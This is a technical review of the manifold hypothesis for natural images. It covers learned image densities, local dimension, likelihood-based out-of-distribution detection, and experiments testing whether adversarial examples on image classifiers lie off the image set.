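| 0.003 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 2.9 |

The same distribution has about one, two or three dimensions, depending on the noise level. These numbers are close to whole only because of the levels chosen, since the sum is 1.5 at s = 0.1 and 2.5 at s = 0.01. If a distribution had hundreds of variances that fell off gradually, the sum would never settle at any value as the noise level changed.

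Rounding adds a lower limit. If a file stored the three numbers in steps of 1/255, as it stores pixel values, a denoiser could remove noise of 0.0003 perfectly by rounding to the nearest step, and the sum would fall from nearly 3 to 0.

### A network that outputs a density

If natural images don't form a set with a sharp boundary, the natural thing to estimate is their probability density. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network that estimates this density in one pass for any image and any noise level.

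An ordinary diffusion model learns only the score, which is the slope of the log density. Comparing the densities of two images requires adding up the slopes along a path between them, and the path may cross regions without training data, where the learned score is unreliable. Guth and colleagues show this with an equal mixture of two normal distributions in 1,000 dimensions, with standard deviations 1 and 4. Nearly all samples lie close to one of two spheres, with radii of about 32 and 126, and almost none lie between them. Training on the score alone gave the wrong density for one sphere relative to the other, and the error depended on the network's random starting weights.

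Noise offers a way around the gap. With enough noise the two groups merge, so one can compare them by following the density up to a high noise level from one group and back down to the other. This requires the densities at all noise levels to fit together. Write t for the noise variance s², x for a clean image and y for its noisy version. The network outputs the energy U(y, t), which is minus the logarithm of the density of noisy images at y, and the training has two objectives:

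- The slope of U with respect to the image should match (y − x) / t. This is the usual denoising task of a diffusion model.
- The slope of U with respect to the noise variance should match D / (2t) − |y − x|² / (2t²).

The second expression is the slope in t of minus the log density of the noise. Averaged over all clean images that could have turned into y, it equals the true slope of the energy in t. Because the network has to get both slopes right, its energies are correct up to a single constant shared by all images and noise levels. At the highest noise level, with s about 32 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the noisy images are almost exactly normally distributed, with an average energy of (D/2) log(2πe t). Matching the network's average energy to that value fixes the constant.

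The resulting density is normalized (it adds up to 1 over pixel space), but only approximately, because no theorem guarantees that a low training error gives an accurate energy. The network computes the densities of 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while an ordinary diffusion model would take more than three hours. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to noise that is correlated between pixels.

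On colour ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, encoding a test image took an average of 3.36 bits per value, compared with 2.99 to 3.81 for seven earlier models. The comparison is loose because, as Guth and colleagues point out, differences in how researchers shrink the images and convert densities to probabilities can shift such figures by 0.5 bits or more.

### Two networks trained on different images

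A density model can do well on average and still be unreliable for individual images. Guth and colleagues therefore split the training images into two halves, drew N images from each half and trained a separate network on each sample. They then compared the two networks' log densities on all 2N images, each of which only one network was trained on. With N = 10 or 100, the networks disagreed strongly. The gap narrowed as N grew, and at N = 100,000 the two values were nearly the same for every image. The most probable images needed the most training data before the networks agreed.

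This result rules out memorisation, since a network that had stored its training images would give them much higher densities than the other network did. It also shows that 100,000 images are enough to make the density estimates stable, far fewer than standard theory requires in thousands of dimensions. It cannot show that the estimates are correct, because the two networks have the same architecture and could share the same errors. Guth and colleagues acknowledge this, and rely on the small number of bits needed to encode images as evidence that the shared error is small.

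### Probable and improbable photographs

The rest of the analysis uses grey images for training, so D is 4,096. The average log density corresponds to a factor of 13.8 per pixel, compared with 1 for a uniform distribution over the whole cube of possible images. Natural images therefore take up as much volume as images whose pixels each vary freely over 7% of their range, or about 18 of the 256 grey levels. This comes to roughly 10^5,180 natural images out of 10^9,860 possible ones.

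Across the 50,000 test images, the density varies by a factor of up to 2,750 per pixel, or about 10 to the power 14,000 for the whole image. Low-density images still turn up in the dataset because there are correspondingly more of them. The chance of drawing an image of a given density is that density multiplied by the volume of all images that share it, and the two factors nearly cancel. Simpler models, such as one that treats an image as a sum of many independent parts, do not reproduce the wide spread seen in photographs, because the law of large numbers gives nearly every image the same log density.

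The most probable images show a small object on a blank background, and the least probable are full of dense texture. Changing an image's brightness hardly affected its density, but raising its contrast lowered it. Contrast alone can't explain the spread. If two groups of images were identical except that one had half the contrast, their densities would differ by a factor of 2 per pixel. A factor of 2,750 per pixel would need a 2,750-fold range of contrast, but a file with 256 levels allows at most a 255-fold range.

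The highest densities depend on scale. Blurring with noise of one grey level limits any density to about 100 per pixel, and the curve that Guth and colleagues fitted to the log densities puts 3% to 4% of the test images above that limit. The densities of those images depend partly on how the network fills the space between grey levels, which stored files contain no information about. The densities of the remaining images still differ by thousands of powers of ten.

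A photograph's density keeps rising as it fades to uniform grey, so any two photographs are connected by a path of probable images through grey, rather than lying in separate pieces. This agrees with the thought experiment of dimming the lights on a cat and raising them on a dog. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel sharply lowered the density for images of medium or high probability, as expected of a strongly curved set. For densely textured images, it slightly raised the density, because the average of two textures is another texture with slightly less contrast.

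### Local dimension by image and scale

Guth and colleagues define the effective dimension around an image as the lowest possible denoising loss for that image. Yeats and colleagues averaged the same quantity over a dataset, and averaging it over the three-number distribution gives the sums in the table above. Guth and colleagues also prove that the effective dimension equals D minus the rate at which the average energy of the noisy copies rises with log s, which is the principle behind FLIPD.

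At high noise levels the effective dimension of every image is close to zero, because the whole set of photographs looks like one point. As the noise falls, the dimension rises, and at the lowest levels it approaches the full 4,096. In between, for s from about 0.00003 to 0.1, images at the same noise level span nearly the whole range of dimensions. Sparse images keep a low dimension down to small noise levels, while densely textured ones already have nearly full dimension when the noise is a sizeable fraction of the brightness range.

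Below a noise level of about 0.003, the estimated dimension reflects the network more than the photographs. Noise that small is finer than one grey level, so a perfect denoiser for stored files would return a dimension of 0 for every image. The network's estimate instead rises to 4,096 because its design gives every point of pixel space a positive density, and it would rise this way even if the photographs lay on a perfectly thin surface. Guth and colleagues note the limit set by the grey levels and suggest it may explain a brief dip in the curves. The informative range of noise levels is therefore roughly 0.003 to 0.1.

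These results are hard to reconcile with the manifold hypothesis in its simple form. The dimension depends on the image and the noise level, so no single d describes the data. Some images can vary substantially in almost every direction. Guth and colleagues add that the dimensions are still too high to explain how networks learn densities from so few images, and conclude that the density must have some further regularity that no one has yet described.

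A defender of the manifold hypothesis could accept much of this. A year earlier, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues had already allowed for a dimension that varies or a probability that is only concentrated near a manifold. If images occupy a thin set with some thickness, the dimension should rise towards D as the noise falls. If the set is stratified, the dimension should be low for a bird on a blank sky and high for a forest floor.

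Contrast explains another part of the variation between images. Multiplying all three spreads in the worked example by ten raises the dimension at s = 0.03 from 2.0 to 2.9, although this only enlarges the set. A photograph with strong contrast will likewise appear to have more dimensions than a faint copy of itself at the same noise level. Repeating the measurement on images of equal contrast would show how much of the difference comes from content.

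Neither relaxation predicts that dense textures have nearly full dimension at a noise level of several per cent of the brightness range. If the textured images are treated as a stratum of dimension close to 4,096, the set is no longer low-dimensional in the sense that made the hypothesis useful. Small images are probably the worst case, because shrinking a photograph to 64 by 64 pixels reduces each leaf or stone to a pixel or two, which makes neighbouring pixels more independent than in the original. The ratio of effective to ambient dimension may well be lower for larger photographs, but these experiments do not test this.

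### Distant pixels that vary independently

A plausible reason that dimension rises with texture is that different parts of a photograph vary largely independently, so each part adds its own directions. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam, 2024) makes a related argument against relying on the manifold hypothesis alone. If two pixels are independent, a plot of one value against the other fills a rectangle. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the points crowd around the diagonal, which is the kind of structure that the manifold hypothesis describes.

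They illustrate this with 100 random greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Plotted against each other, the values of the adjacent pixels (8, 8) and (8, 9) form a band along the diagonal, while those of (8, 8) and the distant pixel (14, 28) form a scattered cloud. When they kept only images in which pixel (9, 8) was close to its median value, (8, 8) and (9, 12) looked almost completely independent, although they are only four pixels apart.

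A Markov random field describes this pattern. It consists of a probability distribution and a graph whose nodes are the pixels. Two groups of pixels are independent given the values of any set of pixels that separates them in the graph. Linking each pixel only to its neighbours is too crude, because a one-pixel border around a hole in a photograph rarely contains all the information that the rest of the picture provides about what belongs inside. Vandermeulen and colleagues therefore link each pixel to every pixel within a certain number of steps. In their example, a photograph of a cat with part of the face missing, a border 12 pixels wide is enough to show that the hole contains a cat's face, and the rest of the photograph adds little.

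The benefit is in the number of images needed. For a reasonably smooth density in D dimensions, the error of the best estimator shrinks like

n^(−1/(2 + D))

where n is the number of images. Under the Markov assumption, D gives way to r, the size of the largest group of pixels that are all linked to each other. This number depends on the width of the links and stays the same however large the photograph is. The dimension of the images, on the other hand, can keep growing with their size, so the theory explains learning without requiring a low dimension.

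The gain is smaller with realistic numbers. Halving the error takes 2^(2 + r) times as many images. If each pixel is linked to all others within six steps, counting diagonals, the largest fully linked group is a block of 7 by 7 pixels, so r is 49 and the factor is about 2 × 10^15. This is much better than 2^4098 but still far more than the two networks of Guth and colleagues needed, so the Markov property can be at most part of the missing regularity.

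The scatter plots are also weak evidence about dimension. A cloud that fills a rectangle shows only that the set has at least two dimensions, and a curved set of dimension 20 could fill the rectangle for every pair of pixels. Independence between regions is compatible with a manifold. If each of ten independent regions of an image lies on a surface of dimension 5, the whole image lies on a manifold of dimension 50. Independence does conflict with a dimension that stays small and fixed as the image gets larger. Vandermeulen and colleagues present their view as an addition to the manifold hypothesis, which they say describes local structure well.

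### Likelihood as a test of membership

If natural images are described by a density rather than a set, the obvious way to decide whether an image is natural is to compute its likelihood, the density or probability that a trained model assigns to it. *PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) did this for adversarial examples using PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from those before it, so that multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole image. The paper then ranked each new image against the training images, so that one less probable than 99% of them scored 0.01. Unaltered test images should have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, but adversarial images had scores concentrated near zero, regardless of the attack or the targeted classifier. Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie mainly in regions of low probability under the training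 distribution, which restates the off-manifold explanation in terms of density.

The method depends on likelihood being a good measure of membership, and Eric Nalisnick and colleagues cast doubt on that in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). Models they trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test images. Models trained on the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST likewise assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. Yet these models never generate house numbers or digits when sampled.

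Guth and colleagues explain how this can happen even with a correct density. Suppose images come in two groups, each spread evenly over its own region of pixel space. The density within a group is the group's frequency divided by the region's volume, and the volume grows like the region's width to the power D. Suppose also that the second group makes up one image in a trillion and that the first group's region is 1% wider in every direction. With 3,072 coordinates, the difference in width makes the second group's density higher by a factor of 1.01^3072, or about 2 × 10^13. After accounting for its low frequency, the second group still has a density about 19 times higher than the first, although an image from it would almost never be drawn.

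Hamid Kamkari and colleagues, who also developed FLIPD, give a geometric version in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024). Near simple images, a model's density is high but confined to a region that is thin in most directions, so the region holds almost no probability. A low local intrinsic dimension indicates this thinness. Kamkari and colleagues therefore treat an image as out of distribution (OOD) if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local intrinsic dimension is low. This account agrees with the neighbour-based dimension estimates of Pope and colleagues, which are lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, and with the ImageNet results, in which the most probable images had the lowest effective dimension.

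Another possible fix is to reject images whose log density is far from the average in either direction. This would work if all natural images had nearly the same log density, but the range on ImageNet is so wide that the test would have to accept almost any image with a log density between those of a blank wall and a gravel path.

Precision is a further obstacle. The two networks trained on separate data disagreed by about 0.1 decibels per dimension, which is small compared with the differences between images but amounts to a factor of about 10^41 in density over 4,096 pixels. Guth and colleagues also warn that nothing controls the learned density away from the training data, so it may be unreliable for detecting foreign images. When they altered photographs step by step to raise the density, the results were mostly smoother pictures with visible artefacts, and in one case the density rose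 by a factor of more than 5 per pixel. An attacker who can change an image in this way could pass a test that rejects only low likelihoods.

The paradox undermines PixelDefend's result less than it might seem to, because an adversarial image is a natural one with a faint, noise-like pattern added, and adding such a pattern usually lowers a photograph's density. PixelDefend's weakness is that it compares each image with the whole dataset, and a plain image with added speckle may still have a higher density than an untouched photograph of gravel. Comparing an altered image with its own original avoids this problem, but a defender who receives only the altered image can't make that comparison.

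### Off the manifold by degrees

In the three-number example, moving a sample from the centre by 0.05 in the second direction lowers its density by 12%. Moving it the same distance in the third direction, which is five standard deviations, lowers the density by a factor of about 270,000. Both moves stay within the support, because a normal distribution gives every point a positive density, but the move in the third direction is clearly more "off-manifold". This difference fades at a coarser scale. After blurring with noise of 0.3, each move changes the density by less than 2%.

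The off-manifold explanation can therefore be restated without a sharply bounded manifold. A change to an image is off-manifold at noise level s to the extent that it points in directions in which natural images near that one vary by less than s. This definition requires a choice of s, and the size of the attack is a reasonable one. A typical attack on colour photographs changes each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. At that scale, most directions around a sparse photograph are off-manifold, so a random change is nearly always off-manifold too, while almost no directions around a dense texture are off-manifold. If off-manifold changes cause errors, attacks of equal size should succeed more easily on sparse photographs than on textured ones, provided the classifier is about equally sure of both.

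*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) describes robustness as "escape". For each image x, let φ(x) be the size of the smallest change that a given attack can make to cause the classifier to give up the correct label. Size can be measured in any suitable way. The main quantity is the share of images with φ(x) at most δ, and the theory describes how this share grows with the budget δ.

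These definitions need only a probability distribution and a measure of size, so they would work equally well for a density over pixel space. For the theorems, Huang also assumes that the images lie on a compact manifold of fixed dimension m and that their distribution has a density on it. A compact manifold without an edge can't fill a region of pixel space, so a density like that of Guth and colleagues falls outside these assumptions. Whoever applies the theory chooses the manifold, which may contain all natural images, the images of one class, or a set of latent codes.

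The dimension matters for the predictions. When the budget grows by a small amount u, the newly vulnerable share grows in proportion to u^γ, with

γ = (m − k) / β

Here k is the number of directions along the manifold in which φ stays constant, and β describes how steeply φ rises in the others, with β = 1 for a steady rise. Ordinarily the decision boundary is smooth and φ changes in only one direction. Then k = m − 1 and β = 1, so γ = 1 whatever the dimension. If vulnerability instead spreads from a single weak image with β = 1, then γ = m. For handwritten digits, published estimates of the dimension would put γ between about 10 and 150 in this second case.

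## Testing whether adversarial examples leave the image set

The off-manifold explanation makes a claim about particular images, so researchers have tried to check it by measurement. Most of the tests follow the same steps:

1. Take a natural image x and an adversarial example x + δ made from it.
2. Build a model of the image set near x, usually a flat piece with k independent directions that stand in for the tangent directions.
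3. Split δ into a tangent part, which lies along the flat piece, and a normal part, which is perpendicular to it.
4. Compare the length of the normal part with the length of δ.

The length of the normal part is the distance from the adversarial example to the modelled set. A length equal to that of δ means the attack moved the image straight out of the set, while a length close to zero means it moved the image along the set.

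### Letters with a known drawing rule

Stutz and colleagues first ran the test on FONTS, a dataset they built for it. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces from Google Fonts, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random and drawn at 28 by 28 pixels. As with the discs, a drawing rule produces every image. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image (two for shift, two for shear, one for scale and one for rotation), so the image set has at most six dimensions near any image.

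Stutz and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images with five random starts each, changing every pixel by at most 0.3 and stopping as soon as the classifier's prediction changed. For each of the 4,377 adversarial examples, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched over the six numbers for the nearest image that the drawing rule can produce. The search almost always returned the original test image, so the distance to the set was about equal to the length of δ. They concluded that adversarial examples leave the set in an almost perpendicular direction.

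Handwritten characters have no drawing rule, so the test on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST with 240,000 training images, estimated the set from nearest neighbours. For each adversarial example, the model of the set was the plane through x spanned by the differences between x and the example's 50 nearest neighbours. A least-squares fit gave the part of δ that lies in the plane. Over 3,837 adversarial examples, the distance to the plane again roughly matched the length of δ. Adversarial examples were also well away from the plane in similar tests on Fashion-MNIST, and when the plane was centred on the average of the neighbours instead of on x.

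Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose the classifier's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is constant over all natural images near x. The gradient of the loss then has no component tangent to the set, so an attack that follows the gradient must start at a right angle to the set. The assumption of constant loss is weak, because Stutz and colleagues themselves find on-manifold adversarial examples, and near those the loss must rise along the set. The loss can also be low without being constant. If it is tiny in every direction near x, its gradient is tiny too, and the argument doesn't establish how that gradient divides between tangent and normal directions.

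### What a random direction does

Suppose someone adds random noise instead of an adversarial change, drawing each pixel's change independently from the same Gaussian distribution. On average, the noise's squared length spreads evenly over all D dimensions, so a k-dimensional plane receives k/D of it. With 784 pixels, the 50-dimensional plane receives 6.4% of the squared length. The normal part keeps the other 93.6%, which is 97% of the length. For almost every random direction, the normal part keeps between 95% and 98% of the length. The average is 99.6% for the six dimensions of FONTS, and would be 90% even for a digit with 152 dimensions, the highest estimate for MNIST.

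Random noise therefore also moves an image almost perpendicularly off the set, to a distance about equal to the length of the noise. Stutz and colleagues' result is correct as a description, but a change unrelated to the classifier would have given nearly the same result, so theirs cannot show that attacks favour normal directions.

The distance is also a poor statistic for this purpose. A change whose tangent part is 10% of its length has a distance of 99.5% of its length. For a random change, the tangent part is 25% and the distance is 97%. The two distances are hard to tell apart in a histogram, although one tangent part is two and a half times as long as the other. Reporting the length of the tangent part and comparing it with the chance value, √(k/D) times the length of δ, would be better.

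Stutz and colleagues ran two other controls. On EMNIST, they made on-manifold adversarial examples by searching a generator's latent codes. These lay closer to the plane than ordinary adversarial examples, although they usually involved larger pixel changes. In the tests that centred the plane on the neighbours' average, clean test images also lay closer than ordinary adversarial examples. These controls show that the plane, though crude, captures some of the ways characters vary. The study still lacks a control using random noise of the same length as δ.

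Comparing adversarial changes with random noise helps test the off-manifold explanation because random noise of the size used in attacks rarely fools a classifier. If both leave the image set at about the same angle, leaving the set can't by itself cause the error. At most it is a precondition, and something else has to explain why a few directions normal to the set change the classifier's answer and most do not. Xiong and colleagues report that adversarial examples commonly lie in low-density regions of the data, but this finding needs the same caution because photographs with random speckle lie there too.

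### Planes from an autoencoder

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, suggest why the perpendicular directions might be special. The decision boundary is the surface in pixel space where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. In their account, training first pulls this boundary close to the image set and then bends it into shallow dimples, so that each training image ends up on the correct side. The classifier's output changes steeply in the perpendicular directions because that lets the dimples stay shallow. An attacker then needs only a short perpendicular step to cross the boundary.

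In toy examples where the data lay on a flat sheet in a three-dimensional cube, the decision boundary moved close to the sheet within a few rounds of training, and the attack directions were almost perpendicular to the sheet. A random direction in three dimensions has on average two thirds of its squared length in the sheet, so chance does not explain this result. Whether the same happens with photographs is an open question.

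For real images, Shamir and colleagues built the plane from an autoencoder. They slightly changed each of the k entries in an image's compressed code, decoded the result and recorded how the picture changed. These k recorded changes span the plane. For CIFAR-10 they trained the autoencoder only on airplanes and cars, and for ImageNet only on goldfish and white sharks. They divided the length of each adversarial change by the length of its tangent part and, unlike Stutz and colleagues, compared this ratio with the value expected for a random direction, √(D/k). A higher ratio means the change is closer to perpendicular to the plane.

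| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient dimension D | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimension k of the plane | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Ratio expected for a random direction | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Ratio measured for adversarial changes | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Share of the effect on the classifier due to the tangent part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed by an attack confined to the plane, relative to an unrestricted attack | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |

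Adversarial changes are more perpendicular to the plane than random ones only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly, with 18% of their length in the plane against 20% by chance. On ImageNet they lean slightly towards the plane (18% against 15%), and on MNIST their tangent part is about twice that of a random direction (27% against 14%). The chance ratios of total length to tangent length are slightly too low, because the derivation treats the average of a quotient as the quotient of the averages. For MNIST the correct ratio is about 7.3, which makes the gap a little wider. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can already handle it. They also correctly point out that any ratio above √2 means an angle of more than 45 degrees to the plane, but a random direction easily exceeds that ratio too.

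If the classifier is roughly linear near x, the last two rows add little separate evidence, because both results follow almost entirely from the ratio. The tangent part contributes almost nothing to the classifier's error, and an attack that has to stay in the plane must go up to six times as far. Let g be the gradient that the attack follows and R the ratio. The tangent part of g then has length |g|/R, so an attack confined to the plane has to travel R times as far, and the tangent part of an unrestricted change contributes 1/R² of the effect. The measured ratios give multiples of 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 and effect shares of 7%, 3% and 3%, all close to what Shamir and colleagues found. The linear calculation also predicts that an attack that can't move along the plane must go 2% to 4% farther, and they measured 1% to 3%.

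Confining an attack to the image set should therefore be compared with confining it to a randomly oriented plane of the same dimension. With a linear classifier, a random plane would multiply the distance by about 7 on MNIST, 4.9 on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on ImageNet. By this standard, on-manifold attacks on MNIST and ImageNet are easier than expected for a random plane. The large multiples arise mainly because the plane has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Shamir and colleagues do not report attacks on random planes, how much the ratios vary between images, or results for other values of k.

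The planes may also be in the wrong place. Shamir and colleagues compute each plane at the autoencoder's reconstruction of an image and assume that it has the same orientation at the image itself. The average distance between image and reconstruction was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, while the unrestricted attacks moved images only about 1.0, 0.30 and 0.15, respectively. On ImageNet, the reconstruction is on average about 260 times farther from the image than the adversarial example is. (The paper also gives mean squared errors that imply much smaller reconstruction distances, but even those exceed the attack distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.) If images contain sharp edges, the tangent directions of the image set can change completely when an edge moves by a pixel, so a plane computed that far away is weak evidence about the directions at the original image.

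The pictures are more persuasive than the ratios. When Shamir and colleagues showed the tangent part of an attack alone, it resembled the target class. In one case it opened the loops of an 8 to make it look like a 2, and in another it coloured the ground beneath an aeroplane blue to make the plane look like a ship. The normal part was hard to interpret. Some of the structure in the tangent part comes from the method, because the decoder can only produce changes that look like changes to pictures, so even projected random noise should show some structure. But noise would not specifically move an 8 towards a 2 rather than a 3, so the tangent part of the attack seems to carry information about the classes.

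### Dimension measured inside the network

Another kind of test uses dimension instead of distance. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an ordinary image lies in a low-dimensional set, while an attack can change every coordinate. An adversarial example should therefore lie just off the set, with neighbours from several classes. Because these neighbours together spread over more directions than those of an ordinary image, a neighbour-based estimate of the local intrinsic dimension should be higher.

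They preferred estimated dimension to density because density can miss the difference between ordinary and adversarial points. In their illustration, an ordinary point and an adversarial one each have 50 neighbours within the same radius, at the same average distance. But the distances to successive neighbours grow differently, so the estimated dimension is 1.5 for the ordinary point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

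Ma and colleagues applied the Levina-Bickel formula (dividing by k instead of k − 1) to the activations of a trained classifier, the lists of numbers that each of its layers computes from an image. Their detector works as follows:

1. Draw 100 ordinary training images at random.
2. At each layer, find the distances from the new image's activations to those of its 20 nearest neighbours among the 100 (30 for SVHN), and estimate the dimension.
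3. Give the list of estimates, one per layer, to a logistic regression that outputs the probability that the image is adversarial.

The training set for the logistic regression contained adversarial images, clean images, and images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial change, with the noisy images labeled harmless. This test therefore includes the random-noise control that the projection tests lacked. At the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network, noisy images had almost the same estimates as clean images, while adversarial images had much higher estimates.

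The detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 50%. Against the strongest attack of the time, the detector scored 99% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 98% on SVHN. Two weaker attacks on CIFAR-10 were harder to detect, with scores of 82% and 83%. A detector trained only on the simplest attack still scored between 82% and 93% on the others.

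These results provide little evidence about pixel space. In the CIFAR-10 network, the estimates began to separate adversarial images from others only at the fully connected layers near the end, and did so clearly only at the last one. At the input, where the activations are the pixels, the estimator did no better than guessing. The 20 nearest neighbours are also far from local, because they are drawn from only 100 images across ten classes.

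At the last layer, which outputs one probability per class, the estimate probably reflects the classifier's confidence more than the geometry of images. Suppose the network is confident about all 100 ordinary images, so that the roughly ten images of each class have outputs within about 0.01 of one another. An ordinary cat image then has about ten neighbours at a distance of 0.01 and ten from other classes at about 1.41, so the estimate is about 0.4. An adversarial example that has only just crossed the decision boundary has a probability of one half for each of two classes. The 20 or so images of those classes all lie about 0.71 away, so the logarithms in the formula are close to zero and the estimate is very large. If the attacker continues until the wrong class has a probability of 99%, the example's output is close to those of the ordinary images in that class, and the estimate falls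 back to about 0.4. This can't be the whole explanation, since one attack in the original tests went far past the boundary and the detector still caught it.

### Attacks that undid the robustness claim

Ma and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it, though they did not propose the estimate as a complete defence. They modified the attack to penalise a high dimension estimate. The detector that used every layer caught all of these attacks on all three datasets, and Ma and colleagues concluded that targeting the estimate did not make detection harder.

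Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explain why this test was too weak. The dimension estimate depends on which images are the nearest neighbours, but the gradient only describes how to change the distances to the current ones. Other images become the nearest neighbours as the image moves, so following the gradient does not reliably lower the estimate. The attack also had no limit on the size of its changes and could in principle have turned the image into a real photograph of another class, so if it always failed, it must have got stuck.

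"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tests a detector that uses estimated local dimension to identify adversarial examples. The attack ignored the detector and was designed to make the classifier err with high confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 0.015 cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the attacked images as harmless, compared with 98% of unmodified test images. The paper raises the question of whether a high estimated dimension belongs to adversarial examples in general or is a by-product of certain attacks.

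Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested whether better training could fix the detector. They made adversarial CIFAR-10 images with Carlini and Wagner's attack and measured the share that the detector caught. They varied the attack's confidence setting, which determines how far the wrong class's score must exceed the next highest score.

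| Confidence setting | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same setting | 89% | 65% | 43% | 43% | 40% |
| Trained on all five settings | 45% | 43% | 43% | 44% | 42% |
| Trained on the same setting, images made to fool another network | 1% | 10% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

Even a detector trained on the exact attack it would face missed more than half of the adversarial images at confidence settings of 20 and above. Training on all five settings lowered the detection rate at low confidence without improving it much at high confidence. The last row is less damaging than it looks, because most of those images failed to fool the target network. At a setting of 40, for example, the network still classified 84% of them correctly. An attack that favours changing few pixels by larger amounts was harder to detect even at a setting of 0, where the detector caught 43%. The estimate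 kept some signal, since the detector ranked adversarial images above harmless ones more than 80% of the time on CIFAR-10.

### Detectors since 2025

*Protego* (2025), a detector for transformer-based classifiers, lists local intrinsic dimension among earlier methods that generalise poorly and struggle against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) nevertheless applies the idea to text, estimating the dimension around prompts written to make a language model misbehave. Estimates for single words did not separate these prompts from harmless ones, but estimates for whole prompts did, averaging 19.5 for the adversarial prompts and 3.5 for the harmless ones.

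Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, found a difference in the opposite direction. For each image they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the network's last layer, add it to a reference set of gradients from clean images and estimate the dimension again. The gradients of adversarial images have a lower dimension than those of clean ones. Depending on the attack, the method detected between 93% and 100% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and between 85% and 95% on MS-COCO.

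These rates probably overstate how well the method would work in use. The thresholds are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values for clean images, so about a fifth of clean images fall outside them. The reported detection rates count only adversarial images. The algorithm also takes the test image's label as input. If this is the true label, as in the paper's definition of the gradient, the detector relies on information that would be unavailable in use, because the classifier's answer for an adversarial example differs from the true label. Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly attacks that do not try to evade the detector.

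*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) still lists local intrinsic dimension as an existing method for detecting adversarial examples. It tests its own detector on four standard attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and one diffusion-based attack on ImageNet. All of these attacks target the classifier, not the detector.

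## Generative models as stand-ins for the image set

A flat piece built from neighbours or from an autoencoder approximates the image set only near one image. To cover the whole set, many researchers train a generator and define the image set as every picture it can produce. An attack can then search over latent codes instead of pixels. It changes the code, produces the corresponding picture and checks whether the classifier gets it wrong. Any misclassified picture found this way counts as an on-manifold adversarial example.

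For the discs, the drawing rule F is a perfect generator with latent code (a, b, r). A latent attack changes these values, moving and resizing the disc until the classifier makes a mistake, but it cannot add speckle. Photographs have no known rule like F, so researchers use a trained network instead, and "on-manifold" means only that this particular network can generate the image.

### Searching codes instead of pixels

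Stutz and colleagues used a VAE-GAN, which is a VAE trained together with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish decoded images from real ones. The decoder learns to fool the discriminator, which makes its output more realistic. Training also draws the codes towards a standard normal distribution, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. They trained a separate VAE-GAN on each class and attacked 2,500 test images as follows:

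1. Encode the image x with the encoder for its class y, which gives a code z of ten numbers.
2. Choose a change ζ of at most 0.3 in any entry, and keep every entry of z + ζ between −2 and 2, where most training codes lie.
3. Decode z + ζ, pass the picture to the classifier and compute the loss for class y.
4. Follow the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the decoder, adjust ζ to increase the loss, and repeat up to 40 times or until the predicted class changes.

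On FONTS, the dataset of printed letters, they could also use the true drawing rule in place of a network.

The attacks made changes that a person could describe, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Stutz and colleagues found such examples "significantly harder to obtain" than ordinary adversarial examples. The limit of 0.3 may be one reason, because it keeps the search near the starting image. In ten dimensions, ζ has a length of at most 0.95, whereas the codes of two random images from one class are typically about 4.5 apart.

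Using one generator per class is meant to guarantee label invariance. An attack on an 8 searches only among images from the decoder trained on 8s, which all count as 8s. The guarantee fails if the decoder produces images that don't belong to the class. Stutz and colleagues show an attacked letter A so irregular that they doubt it belongs to the true set.

### Robustness on the generated set and ordinary test error

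To support their claim that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization, Stutz and colleagues trained five classifiers at each of several training-set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images, and compared their test error with the success rate of the latent attack. Training on more images lowered both. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST but less so on Fashion-MNIST, a difference they attribute to the VAE-GANs generating examples too unlike the classifier's real errors. The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed with the test error. Both findings held for several network designs and for other attacks.

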